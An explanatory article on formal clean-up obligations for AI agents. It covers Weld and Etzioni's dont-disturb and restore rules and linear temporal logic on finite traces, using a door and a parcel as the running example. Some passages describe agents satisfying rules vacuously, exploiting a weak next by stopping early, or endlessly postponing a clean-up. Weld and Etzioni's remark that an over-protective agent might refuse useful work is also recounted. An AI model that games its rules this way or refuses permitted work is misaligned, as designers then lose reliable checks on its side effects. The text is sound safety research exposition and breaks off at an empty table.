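# Requiring an agent to undo its own side effects with temporal-logic rules

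## Side effects, traces and temporal logic

A clean-up obligation is a rule that lets an artificial agent change something in its surroundings as long as the agent later changes it back. Similarly, a walker who opens a farm gate has to shut it behind her. Researchers in automated planning and AI safety write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order in which things happen. The rules address cases where an agent achieves its goal exactly as specified but leaves other things in a worse condition than it found them.

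### Goals that leave things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This can happen even if the robot has learned its task perfectly well, because the objective covers one aspect of the room and gives no weight to anything else in it. An agent that optimizes such an objective will accept a large disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

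The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the agent might also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalize every possible disruption. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) likewise describe writing out all such constraints by hand as labour-intensive and brittle. Their objection also applies to clean-up obligations, since someone has to think of the door before writing a rule about it.

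A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of its goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, use nearly the same definition, which does not require the change to be harmful. In one of their examples, a robot finishes its plan still holding a screwdriver, which inconveniences whoever needs it next. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome, but Amodei and colleagues offer a reason for an agent to put things back that holds on average. The state of the world before the agent arrived may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. They grant that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

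Some changes also cannot be undone. No later action can mend the vase, so a duty to restore it would be useless and the designer has to prevent the breakage. Leike and colleagues built a small test around this difference. In a grid of cells, the agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. If it takes the short route, it pushes the box somewhere it can never retrieve it from. If it takes the longer route, it can still push the box back. A score hidden from the agent deducts 5 points for a box stuck beside a wall and 10 for one stuck in a corner. It deducts nothing for a displaced box that the agent could still push back. Under a clean-up obligation, the agent would actually have to reverse the change.

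### Two rooms and a door

A small example shows how such rules work. A closed door connects two rooms, A and B, and the agent can open or close it from either side. The agent starts in A, and its goal is to bring a parcel from B to A and put it down there. It has five actions (open, close, move, pick and drop), each with a cost of 1. Only the agent's actions change anything, which is the usual assumption in classical planning.

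Planners describe a situation like this with fluents. A fluent is a fact about the world that can change over time, such as "the door is open". A state is a description of the world at one moment, and in classical planning it is simply the set of fluents that are true at that moment. Any fluent missing from the set counts as false. An action leads from one state to the next, and its definition has a precondition list (what must be true before the agent can take it), an add list and a delete list. If s is the present state and a is an action whose preconditions hold in s, the next state is

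(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

that is, s without the fluents on the delete list and with those on the add list. Every other fluent keeps its value, which planners call the frame assumption. The action "open" requires a closed door and makes "the door is open" true. The action "move" requires an open door and changes which room the agent is in.

The shortest plan is open, move, pick, move, drop, because the agent has to open the door first, go through the doorway twice, and pick up and put down the parcel. Running the plan produces a trace, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

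| State | Action just taken | Agent | Parcel | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | in A | in B | closed |
| 1 | open | in A | in B | open |
| 2 | move | in B | in B | open |
| 3 | pick | in B | in hand | open |
| 4 | move | in A | in hand | open |
| 5 | drop | in A | in A | open |

In Klassen and colleagues' planning formalism, a fluent is a side effect of a plan if its truth value differs between the initial and final states and the change is not part of the goal. "The door is open" is therefore a side effect, because the door was closed at the start and the goal concerned only the parcel.

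The test compares only the first state with the last, so it would have found no side effects if the agent had shut the door after dropping the parcel. Anyone who cares about what happens in between, such as heat escaping or the dog wandering off, needs a way to describe the whole trace.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, provides one. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a language for specifying concurrent programs. Its formulas combine fluents with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to other moments in the trace. In the examples below, doorOpen, parcelInA and agentInB are fluents. The parcel counts as in A only once it is lying there. The last column refers to the trace above.

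| Operator | Example | Meaning | True in states |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, always | G doorOpen | The door is open now and in every later state. | 1 to 5 |
| F, eventually | F ¬doorOpen | The door is closed now or in some later state. | 0 |
| X, next | X doorOpen | The door is open in the next state. | 0 to 4 |
| U, until | doorOpen U parcelInA | The parcel is in A now or later, and the door stays open until then. | 1 to 5 |
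| Y, yesterday | Y ¬doorOpen | The door was closed in the previous state. | 1 |
| S, since | doorOpen S agentInB | The agent is or has been in B, and the door has been open ever since. | 2 to 5 |

Only two of the four future operators, X and U, are basic. "Eventually p", written F p, abbreviates true U p, and "always p" abbreviates ¬F¬p. The formula p U q holds in state i exactly when q holds in some state j, at i or later, and p holds in every state from i up to but not including j. This means p U q is false if q never holds, even if p holds forever.

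The past operators mirror the future ones, and some rules are much easier to write with them. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example of a passenger who must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. With past operators, the rule says that whenever you take the bus, it was true in the previous state that you had not taken a bus since you bought a ticket. The version with only future operators is longer and harder to read. On finite traces, the two kinds of formula can define exactly the same properties, but Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) note in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that translating one into the other can make a formula exponentially longer. Past operators suit clean-up rules because whether the agent has to close a door depends on how the door came to be open.

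### Traces that end

Pnueli's logic, LTL, describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system that should never halt. An agent that fetches a parcel halts when it is done, so its traces are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied a version of LTL for finite traces, called LTLf (the f stands for "finite"), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf formulas look the same as LTL formulas, but some have different meanings.

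The simplest difference is that a finite trace has a final state. In LTLf, the formula "last" is true only in that state, which is state 5 in the example. It abbreviates ¬X true, "there is no next state", so it is never true on an infinite trace. F(last ∧ ¬doorOpen) therefore means that the run ends with the door closed.

The end of the trace also makes "next" ambiguous, because the last state has no next state. The ordinary X is false there whatever formula it is applied to, so in state 5 both X doorOpen and X ¬doorOpen are false. Logicians therefore add a weak next, which is true by default at the end of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025), which brings several temporal logics together in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes the two as strong and weak next. A designer who picks the wrong one can write a rule that every run breaks in its final state, or one that an agent can satisfy by stopping.

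Combinations of "always" and "eventually" also change meaning on finite traces, though less obviously. On an infinite trace, GF ¬doorOpen means that the door is closed infinitely often. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the door is closed in the last state, because "eventually ¬doorOpen" must hold in that state too, and no later state remains to satisfy it. FG ¬doorOpen, which on an infinite trace means that the door stays closed from some point on, means the same as GF ¬doorOpen on a finite trace. Conditional formulas of the form "whenever p, then later q", which include clean-up obligations, keep their meaning on finite traces.

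### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists classify properties of traces by how a trace can violate them. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally for infinite traces.

A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which the violation cannot be undone. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls such a beginning by its usual name, a "bad prefix". The formula G ¬doorOpen, "the door is never open", is a safety property. In the example, states 0 and 1 already form a bad prefix, because the door has been open once and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that.

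A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite trace has some continuation that gives the whole trace the property. "The door is eventually closed" is a liveness property. In the trace from state 1 onwards, the door is open in all five states, but this does not prove that the agent has broken the rule. The agent can still close the door, and the longer trace then satisfies F ¬doorOpen. The same holds however many more states pass with the door open.

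A useful rule has to require that the door is eventually closed after the agent opens it. If the door starts out closed, "the door is eventually closed" is already true at state 0, so an agent could later open the door and leave it open forever without making the formula false. Alpern and Schneider call properties of this form "leads-to" (every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another) and class them as liveness properties. Their example is guaranteed service, where every request eventually receives an answer.

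An agent might drop the parcel and stop for good, leaving the door open. Alpern and Schneider treat a run that has ended as an infinite one that repeats its final state forever. The door then never closes, so the agent has broken the rule, although no finite part of the trace proves it. In LTLf the trace ends at state 5, and F ¬doorOpen is false in state 1 because no state from there to the end has a closed door. De Giacomo and Vardi put "liveness" in quotation marks when they apply the word to finite traces, because a property that a finished run can visibly lack does not fit the strict definition. An observer who sees the open door in state 5 cannot call it a breach until she knows that the run is over. Without an agreed end or a deadline, the agent can put off closing the door indefinitely and no observer can ever show that it broke the rule.

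Current work on household robots uses rules of both types. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks the behaviour of simulated agents that run on foundation models, the large pretrained models behind today's chatbots. It sorts its safety rules into state invariants, which forbid an unsafe state at all times, and ordering constraints, such as the rule that a stove that is on must eventually be turned off. *SENTINEL* classes the stove rule as a safety rule, but it is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, with the same form as a duty to close a door.

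The designer of the parcel-fetching agent can deal with the open door in three ways. She can ban the agent from opening it. Since nobody else is there to operate the door, the ban amounts to G ¬doorOpen, and since the door is the only way into B, an agent that obeys the ban never fetches the parcel. She can ignore the open door, in which case the five-action plan is the best one and the door stays open. Or she can let the agent open the door but give it an obligation to close it, outstanding from state 1 onwards, which makes the plan longer. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had already given planners rules against disturbing things and rules for restoring them.

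## The 1994 rules: do not disturb, and restore when finished

Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* from Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbidding a robot to injure a human being. They wanted a version that a real planner could obey. In one of their opening scenarios, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user asks a softbot (software robot) to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot does this by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents without first backing them up to tape.

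Unlike the lost documents, the blocked highway can still be put right. Weld and Etzioni wrote a rule called dont-disturb for changes the agent must never make, and one called restore for changes it may make if it reverses them by the time it finishes. They credit earlier planning researchers with forerunners of both, including a brief discussion of "clean up plans". Their claimed contributions are the exact definitions, a way to build the rules into ordinary planners, and an analysis of how much computation this adds.

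### Why the rules are so simple

Weld and Etzioni kept the language of their rules small so that a planner could reason about harm quickly. They considered giving the agent a utility function, a ranking of all states of the world from better to worse, but the agent would then have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan to find it. They preferred an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and follows the rules.

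Weld and Etzioni also considered having a designer specify harm in a general temporal logic, so that the agent could prove each action harmless before taking it. They found this elegant but computationally intractable. Some planners already accepted goals about time, including one that Weld had helped to build, but Weld and Etzioni thought them too inefficient. They were judging the software of 1994, and researchers have since built other planners for temporal-logic goals.

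The other simplifications are standard in classical planning. Besides being the only cause of change, the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, and every action is a single step whose effects are certain. Each action's description must also list every fact the action changes. If a robot lifts one block off another, for example, the description must state that the upper block is no longer on the lower one and that the lower one is now clear. The planner checks its rules against these lists, so it will miss any consequence the designer left out.

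### dont-disturb

The rule dont-disturb(C) protects a condition C, which may contain variables. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action, and let θ be any choice of particular objects for the variables in C. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means "entails". Whatever instance of C holds at the start must hold after every action.

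A designer who wants the door left alone would write dont-disturb(¬doorOpen). The door is closed at the start, so the plan for fetching the parcel breaks the rule with its first action. If the door had been open at the start, the rule would have required nothing, whereas every run that starts with an open door violates G ¬doorOpen at state 0, before the agent acts.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate the difference with a user called Gore, whose files should all be protected from other readers. If one of them is already readable when the agent starts work, it can leave that file as it is, but it must not expose any of the others. This leniency makes any set of dont-disturb rules consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. For rules that demand a condition outright, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set is consistent.

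Weld and Etzioni say that even dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is legal, and that it means the agent may not change the truth value of P for any object. This works only if the planner treats the conjunction as two rules, one protecting P(x) and one protecting ¬P(x). Read literally, the definition would make the rule forbid nothing, because a contradiction never holds at the start.

### Four ways to deal with a threat

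The planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time, each to achieve some condition that the goal or another action needs. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with every dont-disturb rule. Each comparison shows that the effect cannot break the rule, must break it, or breaks it under a condition R that the planner computes.

In the disk example, the rule is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

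The rule protects the condition that f is on tape or still exists as a file, so it forbids the softbot to delete anything without a backup. To free space, the softbot considers deleting the document paper.tex with the command "rm paper.tex". R, the condition under which this command breaks the rule, is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner must now choose one of four repairs.

| Repair | When it is possible | What the planner does | Result for "rm paper.tex" |
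|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start. | It adds the action unchanged. | Impossible, because paper.tex exists at the start. |
| Confront | The action has the effect only under some condition S. | It adds the action and a subgoal: S must be false when the action begins. | Impossible, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. |
| Evade | The effect breaks the rule only if R is true. | It adds the action and a subgoal: R must be false once the action is over. | Possible: the softbot first copies the file to tape. |
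| Refuse | Always. | It rejects the action and looks for another way to meet the need. | Possible: the softbot looks for space elsewhere. |

Under dont-disturb(¬doorOpen), the parcel-fetching agent can use only the last of these repairs, because the door started closed, the action "open" always opens it, and the rule contains no alternative that would allow an open door. The planner therefore rejects "open", and the parcel stays in B.

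Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many candidate plans the planner would have to search. Refusing an action removes some branches of the search, which can make planning faster, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan or never stop searching. The comparison can also be too cautious if the planner has not yet decided which objects an action applies to. The planner's plans are still safe, but it may miss other safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believed an exact comparison would take exponential time in the worst case.

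### restore

A ban is too strong for phones, drawers and kitchen utensils, which an agent has to disturb in order to use. For these Weld and Etzioni defined restore(C), which requires the protected condition to hold only when the plan is over. A sequence of n actions satisfies it if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or goal ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Under restore(C), any instance of C that holds when the agent receives its command must hold again after its last action, unless the goal entails otherwise. The paper's example is restore(compressed(f)), which requires an agent that uncompresses files for its work to compress them again. The agent need not compress files that it found uncompressed.

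The five-action plan for the parcel violates restore(¬doorOpen). Adding "close" at the end satisfies the rule and lengthens the plan to six actions. If the user had asked for both the parcel and an open door, the goal would entail doorOpen and the agent could leave the door open.

The agent must strictly put dont-disturb before its goal, and its goal before restore. Weld and Etzioni take the priority of dont-disturb from Asimov, whose robots obey human orders only when these do not conflict with the First Law. They argue that some conditions are so hazardous that an agent should never cause them, and that a softbot that can free disk space only by deleting valuable documents should refuse the request. They treat tidiness as a background wish of the user, so if every way of carrying out a command leaves one file uncompressed, they think the agent should assume that the command matters more.

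Their definition of restore covers fewer cases than this argument does. Suppose the agent could close the door only from A and its goal was to end up in B. Every successful plan would leave the door open. But the goal specifies only the agent's location and does not entail that the door is open, so no successful plan would satisfy restore(¬doorOpen). The agent can still go ahead, but only because the planner drops clean-up goals it finds no way to meet. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, a 2021 forerunner of the paper by Klassen and colleagues, Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that achieves the goal, as the open door does here, and discretionary if the agent could have avoided it.

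A strict priority order also prevents the designer from weighing a task's importance against its side effects. The agent will complete even a trivial task if doing so leaves a mess of any size covered by restore, but it will not violate a dont-disturb rule even for an urgent task. Neither rule lets the designer tell the agent to open the door only if it will be able to close it again, and otherwise to decline the job. Weld and Etzioni list trade-offs among their open questions and ask whether a planner could handle them without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

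### Planning first and tidying afterwards

The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb rule, ignoring the restore rules. It then compares the effects of each action in that plan with the restore rules, using the same test as before. Wherever an action changes a condition that held at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal to restore it and tries to extend the plan to meet that goal. If it runs out of ways to do so, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

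Suppose a user wants to print a compressed file and restore(compressed(f)) is in force. The first phase produces the plan "uncompress, print". In the second phase, the planner detects that "uncompress" has made a protected condition false, adds the goal that the file be compressed again, and produces "uncompress, print, compress". In the parcel example, the first phase produces the five-action plan and the second adds "close".

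Cleaning can make a mess, so the planner has to test each clean-up action in the same way as the original actions. If a robot would drop crumbs on a clean floor while wiping a countertop, the planner can add a step for sweeping the floor or have the robot catch the crumbs as they fall.

The weakness of this procedure, as Weld and Etzioni point out, is that the planner may commit to an untidy method before it plans how to clean up. Suppose the door is locked, and the agent can either force the lock or use a key. Both methods get it into B, so the first phase may choose force. If the agent can't repair the lock, the second phase fails, even though using the key would have left nothing to repair. The planner could go back and try another method after each such failure, but it might then have to search through every possible way of achieving the goal.

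Weld and Etzioni reply that the problem did not arise in any case they had investigated, such as a softbot that searches old mail files for a message and then compresses them again. They give two reasons. First, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have made these places easy to keep tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers. Second, clean-up goals rarely interfere with each other, so a planner can usually handle them one at a time, in any order, without undoing its earlier work. If both points hold, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals.

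They present the second point as a conjecture and report no measurements for either. Their examples include exceptions. In the crumbs example, one clean-up job interferes with another, and in the disk example, the main command, "rm", has no inverse. A designer can put a dont-disturb rule on a change like that, but only if she recognizes in advance that the agent could not undo it. If the agent cannot complete a clean-up goal, the planner might also search forever without abandoning the goal.

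Klassen and colleagues later avoided the problem by searching from the outset for a plan that both reaches the goal and limits side effects. They say classical planning seems to have overlooked incomplete objectives, and do not cite the 1994 paper. In their method, the planner must first reach the goal and then check every fluent that the goal does not mention. Each check adds a penalty of 1 if the fluent differs from its original value. No other action is penalized, so the plan with the lowest penalty has the fewest side effects, and the agent with the locked door would use the key. The goal still takes priority over avoiding side effects, since every plan has to reach it.

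This guarantee takes considerably more computing time. On one benchmark problem about storage, ordinary planning took 0.4 seconds and produced a plan with 14 side effects. Searching for a plan with fewer side effects took 7 seconds, plus about 1 second to translate the problem, and reduced them to 10. When Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant duplicates of each object, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but the search for fewer side effects took 163.5 seconds, plus 49.8 for the translation. They attribute part of this to their code, which writes out every combination of actions and objects in advance. Even so, the figures support Weld and Etzioni's worry about the computing time a full search would need, even on problems far smaller than those in a real household.

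### Open doors and other people

Restore ignores whatever happens between the first state and the last, as does the test for side effects that compares only those two states. Klassen and McIlraith describe a plan for buying groceries that restore would allow, in which the agent leaves the front door open for the whole trip, then closes and locks it on its return. They suggest measuring how far each intermediate state differs from the initial one and adding up the differences, so that a door left open for longer counts for more. They did not work out how to compute plans that minimize this sum.

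Weld and Etzioni did not want the agent to clean up after others. Their reference state excuses it from any mess that existed before the command, but not from one that somebody else makes while it is working. If a visitor opens the door during the run, the door is closed in W₀ and open in Wₙ, so restore(¬doorOpen) is violated even if the agent never touched the door. The planner examines only the agent's own actions, so it would not add a clean-up goal in this case. The definition and the planner agree only as long as the agent is the sole cause of change.

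Weld and Etzioni considered a version of the rules that names the person or agent whose changes count. A restore rule that names "self" would work as before. If it named "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam, and if it named "everyone", the agent would clean up after all other agents. The corresponding dont-disturb rules would have the agent try to stop Sam or the other agents from causing harm.

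They thought this extension was problematic. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might put away things they have just taken out. It also has no good way to tell when somebody has finished, so it could start tidying while Sam is still at work. They expected an agent that guards users against their own mistakes to be extremely annoying. In a complex world that it cannot fully observe, such an agent might even refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

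## Writing the closed-door rule as a formula

Weld and Etzioni defined their two rules for an agent that nobody else interferes with. Each rule fits on one line of LTLf, so a designer can test it on short traces, including traces in which a colleague also uses the door. Each simple version of the closed-door rule gives the wrong result on at least one of these traces.

In the formulas, "open" is short for doorOpen and "closed" for ¬doorOpen. Two more facts describe the step that led to the current state. iOpen is true if the agent has just opened the door, and ext (for "external") is true if somebody else has just opened or closed it. The agent and somebody else never both change the door in the same step. In the trace of the parcel-fetching agent, iOpen is true only in state 1 and ext is never true. A trace satisfies a rule if the rule's formula is true in state 0.

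### The ban and the response rule

The ban is closed → G closed, which means that if the door is closed at the start, it is closed in every state. When the agent is the only cause of change, this is dont-disturb(¬doorOpen). If a colleague opens the door while the agent stands still, the trace still breaks the ban, because the formula refers only to the door. A designer who wants to forbid only the agent's act of opening the door can write G ¬iOpen.

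To allow the opening but require a closing, she can write

G(iOpen → F closed).

Whenever the agent opens the door, the door must be closed at some later time. (F also covers the present state, but the door is always open just after the agent opens it.) The five-action plan breaks this rule, and the plan with "close" at the end follows it.

Software engineers call this form the response pattern. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 formal requirements for hardware, communication protocols, avionics and other systems. Response was the most common pattern, with 245 examples. More than half of the requirements came from the three researchers, their collaborators and their students, but response was also the most common pattern among the 251 written by others. In about 10 of the 555, the formula was plainly wrong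 because it did not match its prose description or made no sense, so even specialists have reason to test a formula on a few traces before relying on it.

The pattern is also part of Declare, a language that describes business processes through constraints on the order of tasks. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) write Declare's response constraint as G(a → F b), where a and b are tasks. In the usual terms, given in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023), an event that triggers the constraint is an activation, and the event that must follow is a target. Each opening of the door by the agent is an activation.

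A trace with no activation satisfies the rule vacuously. An agent that never opens the door keeps the response rule, and this is the right result, since nobody asked it to use the door. But the result doesn't show that the agent would close the door after opening it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The formula "every request eventually receives a grant" is true of any trace without a request, whether or not a grant would have followed one. The paper uses this observation to define a measure of vacuity for a trained agent. Without a check of this kind, a designer could count a thousand runs that kept the door rule and not notice that the agent had opened no door in any of them.

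The rule also does not require the door to stay closed. If the agent opens the door and closes it, and a colleague then reopens it, the trace satisfies the rule even though the door ends up open. That is a failure if the designer wants the door closed at the end of the day, but not if the designer wants the agent to answer only for its own openings. The agent does not have to close the door itself, since a colleague who shuts it also makes "closed" true.

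On an infinite trace, the agent can also take longer to close the door each time. Suppose it closes the door after one minute the first time, two minutes the second, four the third, and so on, and reopens it one minute after each closing. The agent always closes the door eventually, so the trace satisfies the rule, even though the door is open nearly all the time.

In these cases the rule may be too lenient. It is too strict if the door is open when the agent arrives, because under the response rule every opening counts as a disturbance, even one that repairs a disturbance. If the agent closes the door for some quiet and then reopens it, the door is back as the agent found it. But the trace breaks the rule, because iOpen is true in the last state and no closing follows.

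The problem gets worse if the designer also requires the agent to reopen the door after each closing. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali show that such a pair of response constraints behaves differently on finite and infinite traces. An agent that runs forever can satisfy both rules by alternating between opening and closing. In a run that ends, the last opening or closing is never followed by the action the rules require, so the agent can satisfy both only by never opening or closing the door. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) handles such conflicts between rules that seem harmless individually by checking all the constraints of a Declare model together as well as one at a time.

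### More than one door

Dwyer and colleagues warn in their online entry, *Response Property Pattern*, that several causes can share one effect. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* gives a trace in which task a occurs twice and then b once, and the single b fulfils both activations. This is harmless with one door, because the agent cannot open a door that is already open, but an agent with two doors could satisfy the rule "whenever you open a door, later close a door" by opening both and then closing only one.

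The designer therefore needs a separate formula for each door d,

G(iOpen(d) → F closed(d)),

and must require all of them. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) has a more compact solution. It extends Declare with conditions that link the data of the activation to the data of the target, so a single constraint can require that both concern the same door. From here on, formulas without d refer to a single door.

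### Who opened it, or whether it is open

Designers often write a shorter version that leaves out the agent:

G(open → F closed).

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, use a language model to translate English safety rules for robots into LTL. The model's instructions include a sample translation of "if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later" as G(is_switchedon(A) → F ¬is_switchedon(A)). Zhan and colleagues use the same form for an oven. The English rule applies when the agent switches on the appliance, but the formula applies whenever the appliance is on, regardless of who switched it on.

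The formula G(open → F closed) is equivalent to GF closed, because F closed is already true whenever the door is closed, so the condition "open →" makes no difference. On a finite trace, GF closed, like FG closed, requires only that the door be closed in the last state. Conditional formulas normally require more than that, as De Giacomo and Vardi noted, but this one does not, because "closed" is the negation of "open".

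The shorter rule requires a robot to leave every door closed, including doors that were open when it arrived and doors that a colleague opened during the run. A household may want this for an oven door.

### The end-state rule

For doors, the designer can limit the requirement to those that were closed at the start:

closed → F(last ∧ closed).

This formula is restore(¬doorOpen) without the exception for goals that entail an open door. It correctly allows an agent to close an open door and reopen it, because the rule applies only if the door was closed at the start.

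The rule still makes the agent close a door that a colleague opened during the run. It can also be too lenient. Suppose the door is open at the start, a colleague closes it for a meeting, and the agent opens it, walks through and leaves it open. The rule doesn't require the agent to close the door, because it was open at the start. Both problems arise because the rule compares the final state with the state at the start of the run, which the colleague has since changed.

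On a finite trace, all doors share the same last state, so if each door is closed at the end, they are all closed at the same time. On an endless trace, each door could be closed infinitely often without all of them ever being closed at once. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses this property of finite traces in a peer-review formula, under which every reviewer eventually reaches a deadline by which they have evaluated all their submissions.

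Software built for infinite traces can get the end-state rule wrong. To use such software on a finite trace, programmers have to add an endless tail. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali studied a common choice, a tail in which a marker called "end" is true and everything else is false. They found that all but one of the standard Declare patterns, including response, have the same truth value with or without this tail. But Declare's propositions are tasks, and no task occurs after a process ends, whereas a door stays as the agent left it. This tail makes doorOpen false as soon as the run ends, so an agent that leaves the door open passes the check for F ¬doorOpen. The three researchers note that repeating the final state is the suitable choice for propositions that describe the world.

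The trace has to record the state of the door, not only the agent's actions. Imagine a garage door with a single button that opens it if it is closed and closes it if it is open. If the door starts closed, it ends closed exactly when the number of presses is even. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf cannot express that a trace has an even length, and for the same reason it cannot express that the number of presses is even.

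### Deadlines and staying by the door

If heat escapes through the open door, it matters when the agent closes it. The deadline rule is

G(iOpen → F≤k closed),

where F≤k closed means that the door is closed now or within the next k steps. This needs no new operator. For k = 2, it is short for closed ∨ X(closed ∨ X closed). In the six-action plan for the parcel, the agent opens the door in state 1 and has closed it in state 6, so the plan keeps the rule for k = 5 and breaks it for k = 4. A deadline turns the response rule into a safety property: once the door has stayed open for k steps after the agent opened it, nothing the agent does later can repair the breach.

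The operator X has to be the strong next. With the weak next, an agent that opens the door and stops before the deadline would satisfy the rule. Some other rules need the weak next. The one Declare pattern that failed De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali's test is meant to forbid two tasks from directly following each other. Written with the strong next, it also forbids one of the tasks from being the last in the run, which the informal descriptions of Declare had missed. De Giacomo and his colleagues corrected the pattern by using the weak next.

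Deadlines can also use clock time. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* attaches an interval to F, so the target must occur within that interval after the activation. Zhan and colleagues give the example of an oven that must be off within ten minutes, G(OvenOn → F[0,10] OvenOff), but they leave timed rules out of their evaluation because current household simulators do not keep accurate time.

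The tightest deadline, k = 1, corresponds to Declare's chain response, G(a → X b). It would be useless here, because the agent would have to close the door before walking through it. Declare also has an alternate response, G(a → X(¬a U b)), which forbids a second a until b has followed the first. A single door always meets this condition, because it can't be opened again until it is closed. The rule would be sensible for the two doors of an airlock, with a as "open either door" and b as "close the open door".

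Instead of limiting the time, the designer can limit what the agent does in the meantime:

G(iOpen → (byDoor U closed)).

After opening the door, the agent must stay beside it until it is closed. If the parcel is at the far end of room B, the agent breaks this rule by leaving the door open while it fetches the parcel. Dwyer and colleagues found 41 response requirements in which some event must not occur between the cause and the effect. U requires the door to be closed eventually, so the agent may not stand by the open door forever, although the weak until, which Declare also uses, would allow this.

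Both rules still treat every opening as a disturbance, so if the door starts open, they fail in the same way as the response rule.

### Recording who changed the door last

In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) observed that the usual temporal operators do not distinguish changes caused by the agent from changes caused by others. Their main example is a database that repairs itself after outside updates leave its records inconsistent. If updates arrive without a pause, the database may never become consistent, and it would be unreasonable to call the repair program faulty. They therefore call a system k-maintainable if, from any state it might get into, the agent can reach a desired state within k steps, provided nobody interferes. They introduced new temporal operators to express this.

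Ordinary operators are enough if the trace records outside changes, as it does with ext. Maintainability is not enough for the clean-up rule, because Nakamura and colleagues fix the set of desired states in advance, while the agent with the door has to restore whatever state existed before it intervened.

The following construction meets both needs. It is not taken from the literature, so its correctness rests on the checks below. The reference state of the door is its state at the start or, if somebody else has changed it since, its state just after their latest change. An obligation is outstanding when the door is open now but was closed in the reference state:

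outstanding = open ∧ [¬ext S ((first ∨ ext) ∧ closed)].

The proposition "first" is true only in state 0. The condition first ∨ ext is true at the start and at every outside change, which are the moments that could set the reference state. Adding "closed" requires that the door was closed at such a moment. The operator S ("since") requires that nobody but the agent has changed the door after that moment, which makes it the latest such moment. If the door is open now, the agent must have opened it, so iOpen can be left out of the formula.

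For several doors, each fact other than "first" takes the door as an argument, as in open(d) and ext(d).

A trace in which the agent and a colleague take turns shows how the reference state moves.

| State | What has just happened | Door | Reference state | Outstanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | closed | closed | no |
| 1 | The agent opens the door. | open | closed | yes |
| 2 | The agent closes it. | closed | closed | no |
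| 3 | A colleague opens it. | open | open | no |
| 4 | The agent closes it. | closed | open | no |
| 5 | The agent reopens it. | open | open | no |
| 6 | The colleague closes it. | closed | closed | no |
| 7 | The agent opens it. | open | closed | yes |

The rule itself concerns the moment when the agent stops. Let "done" be true once the agent has declared its task complete. The finish rule is

G(done → ¬outstanding).

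Unlike the response rule, this is a safety property, because it forbids a specific event, stopping with an obligation outstanding. A program supervising the agent can prevent the breach by not letting the agent stop. Declare systems work similarly. As De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali describe it, a constraint is pending while the run so far does not satisfy it, and the run may end only when it satisfies every constraint. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a robot tries to stop after putting a book on a shelf, and the monitor blocks it because the robot still has to put the mail on a table and visit the television.

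The next table applies four of the rules to short traces. In each, the agent declares itself done at the end.

| Trace | Ban | Response rule | End-state rule | Finish rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
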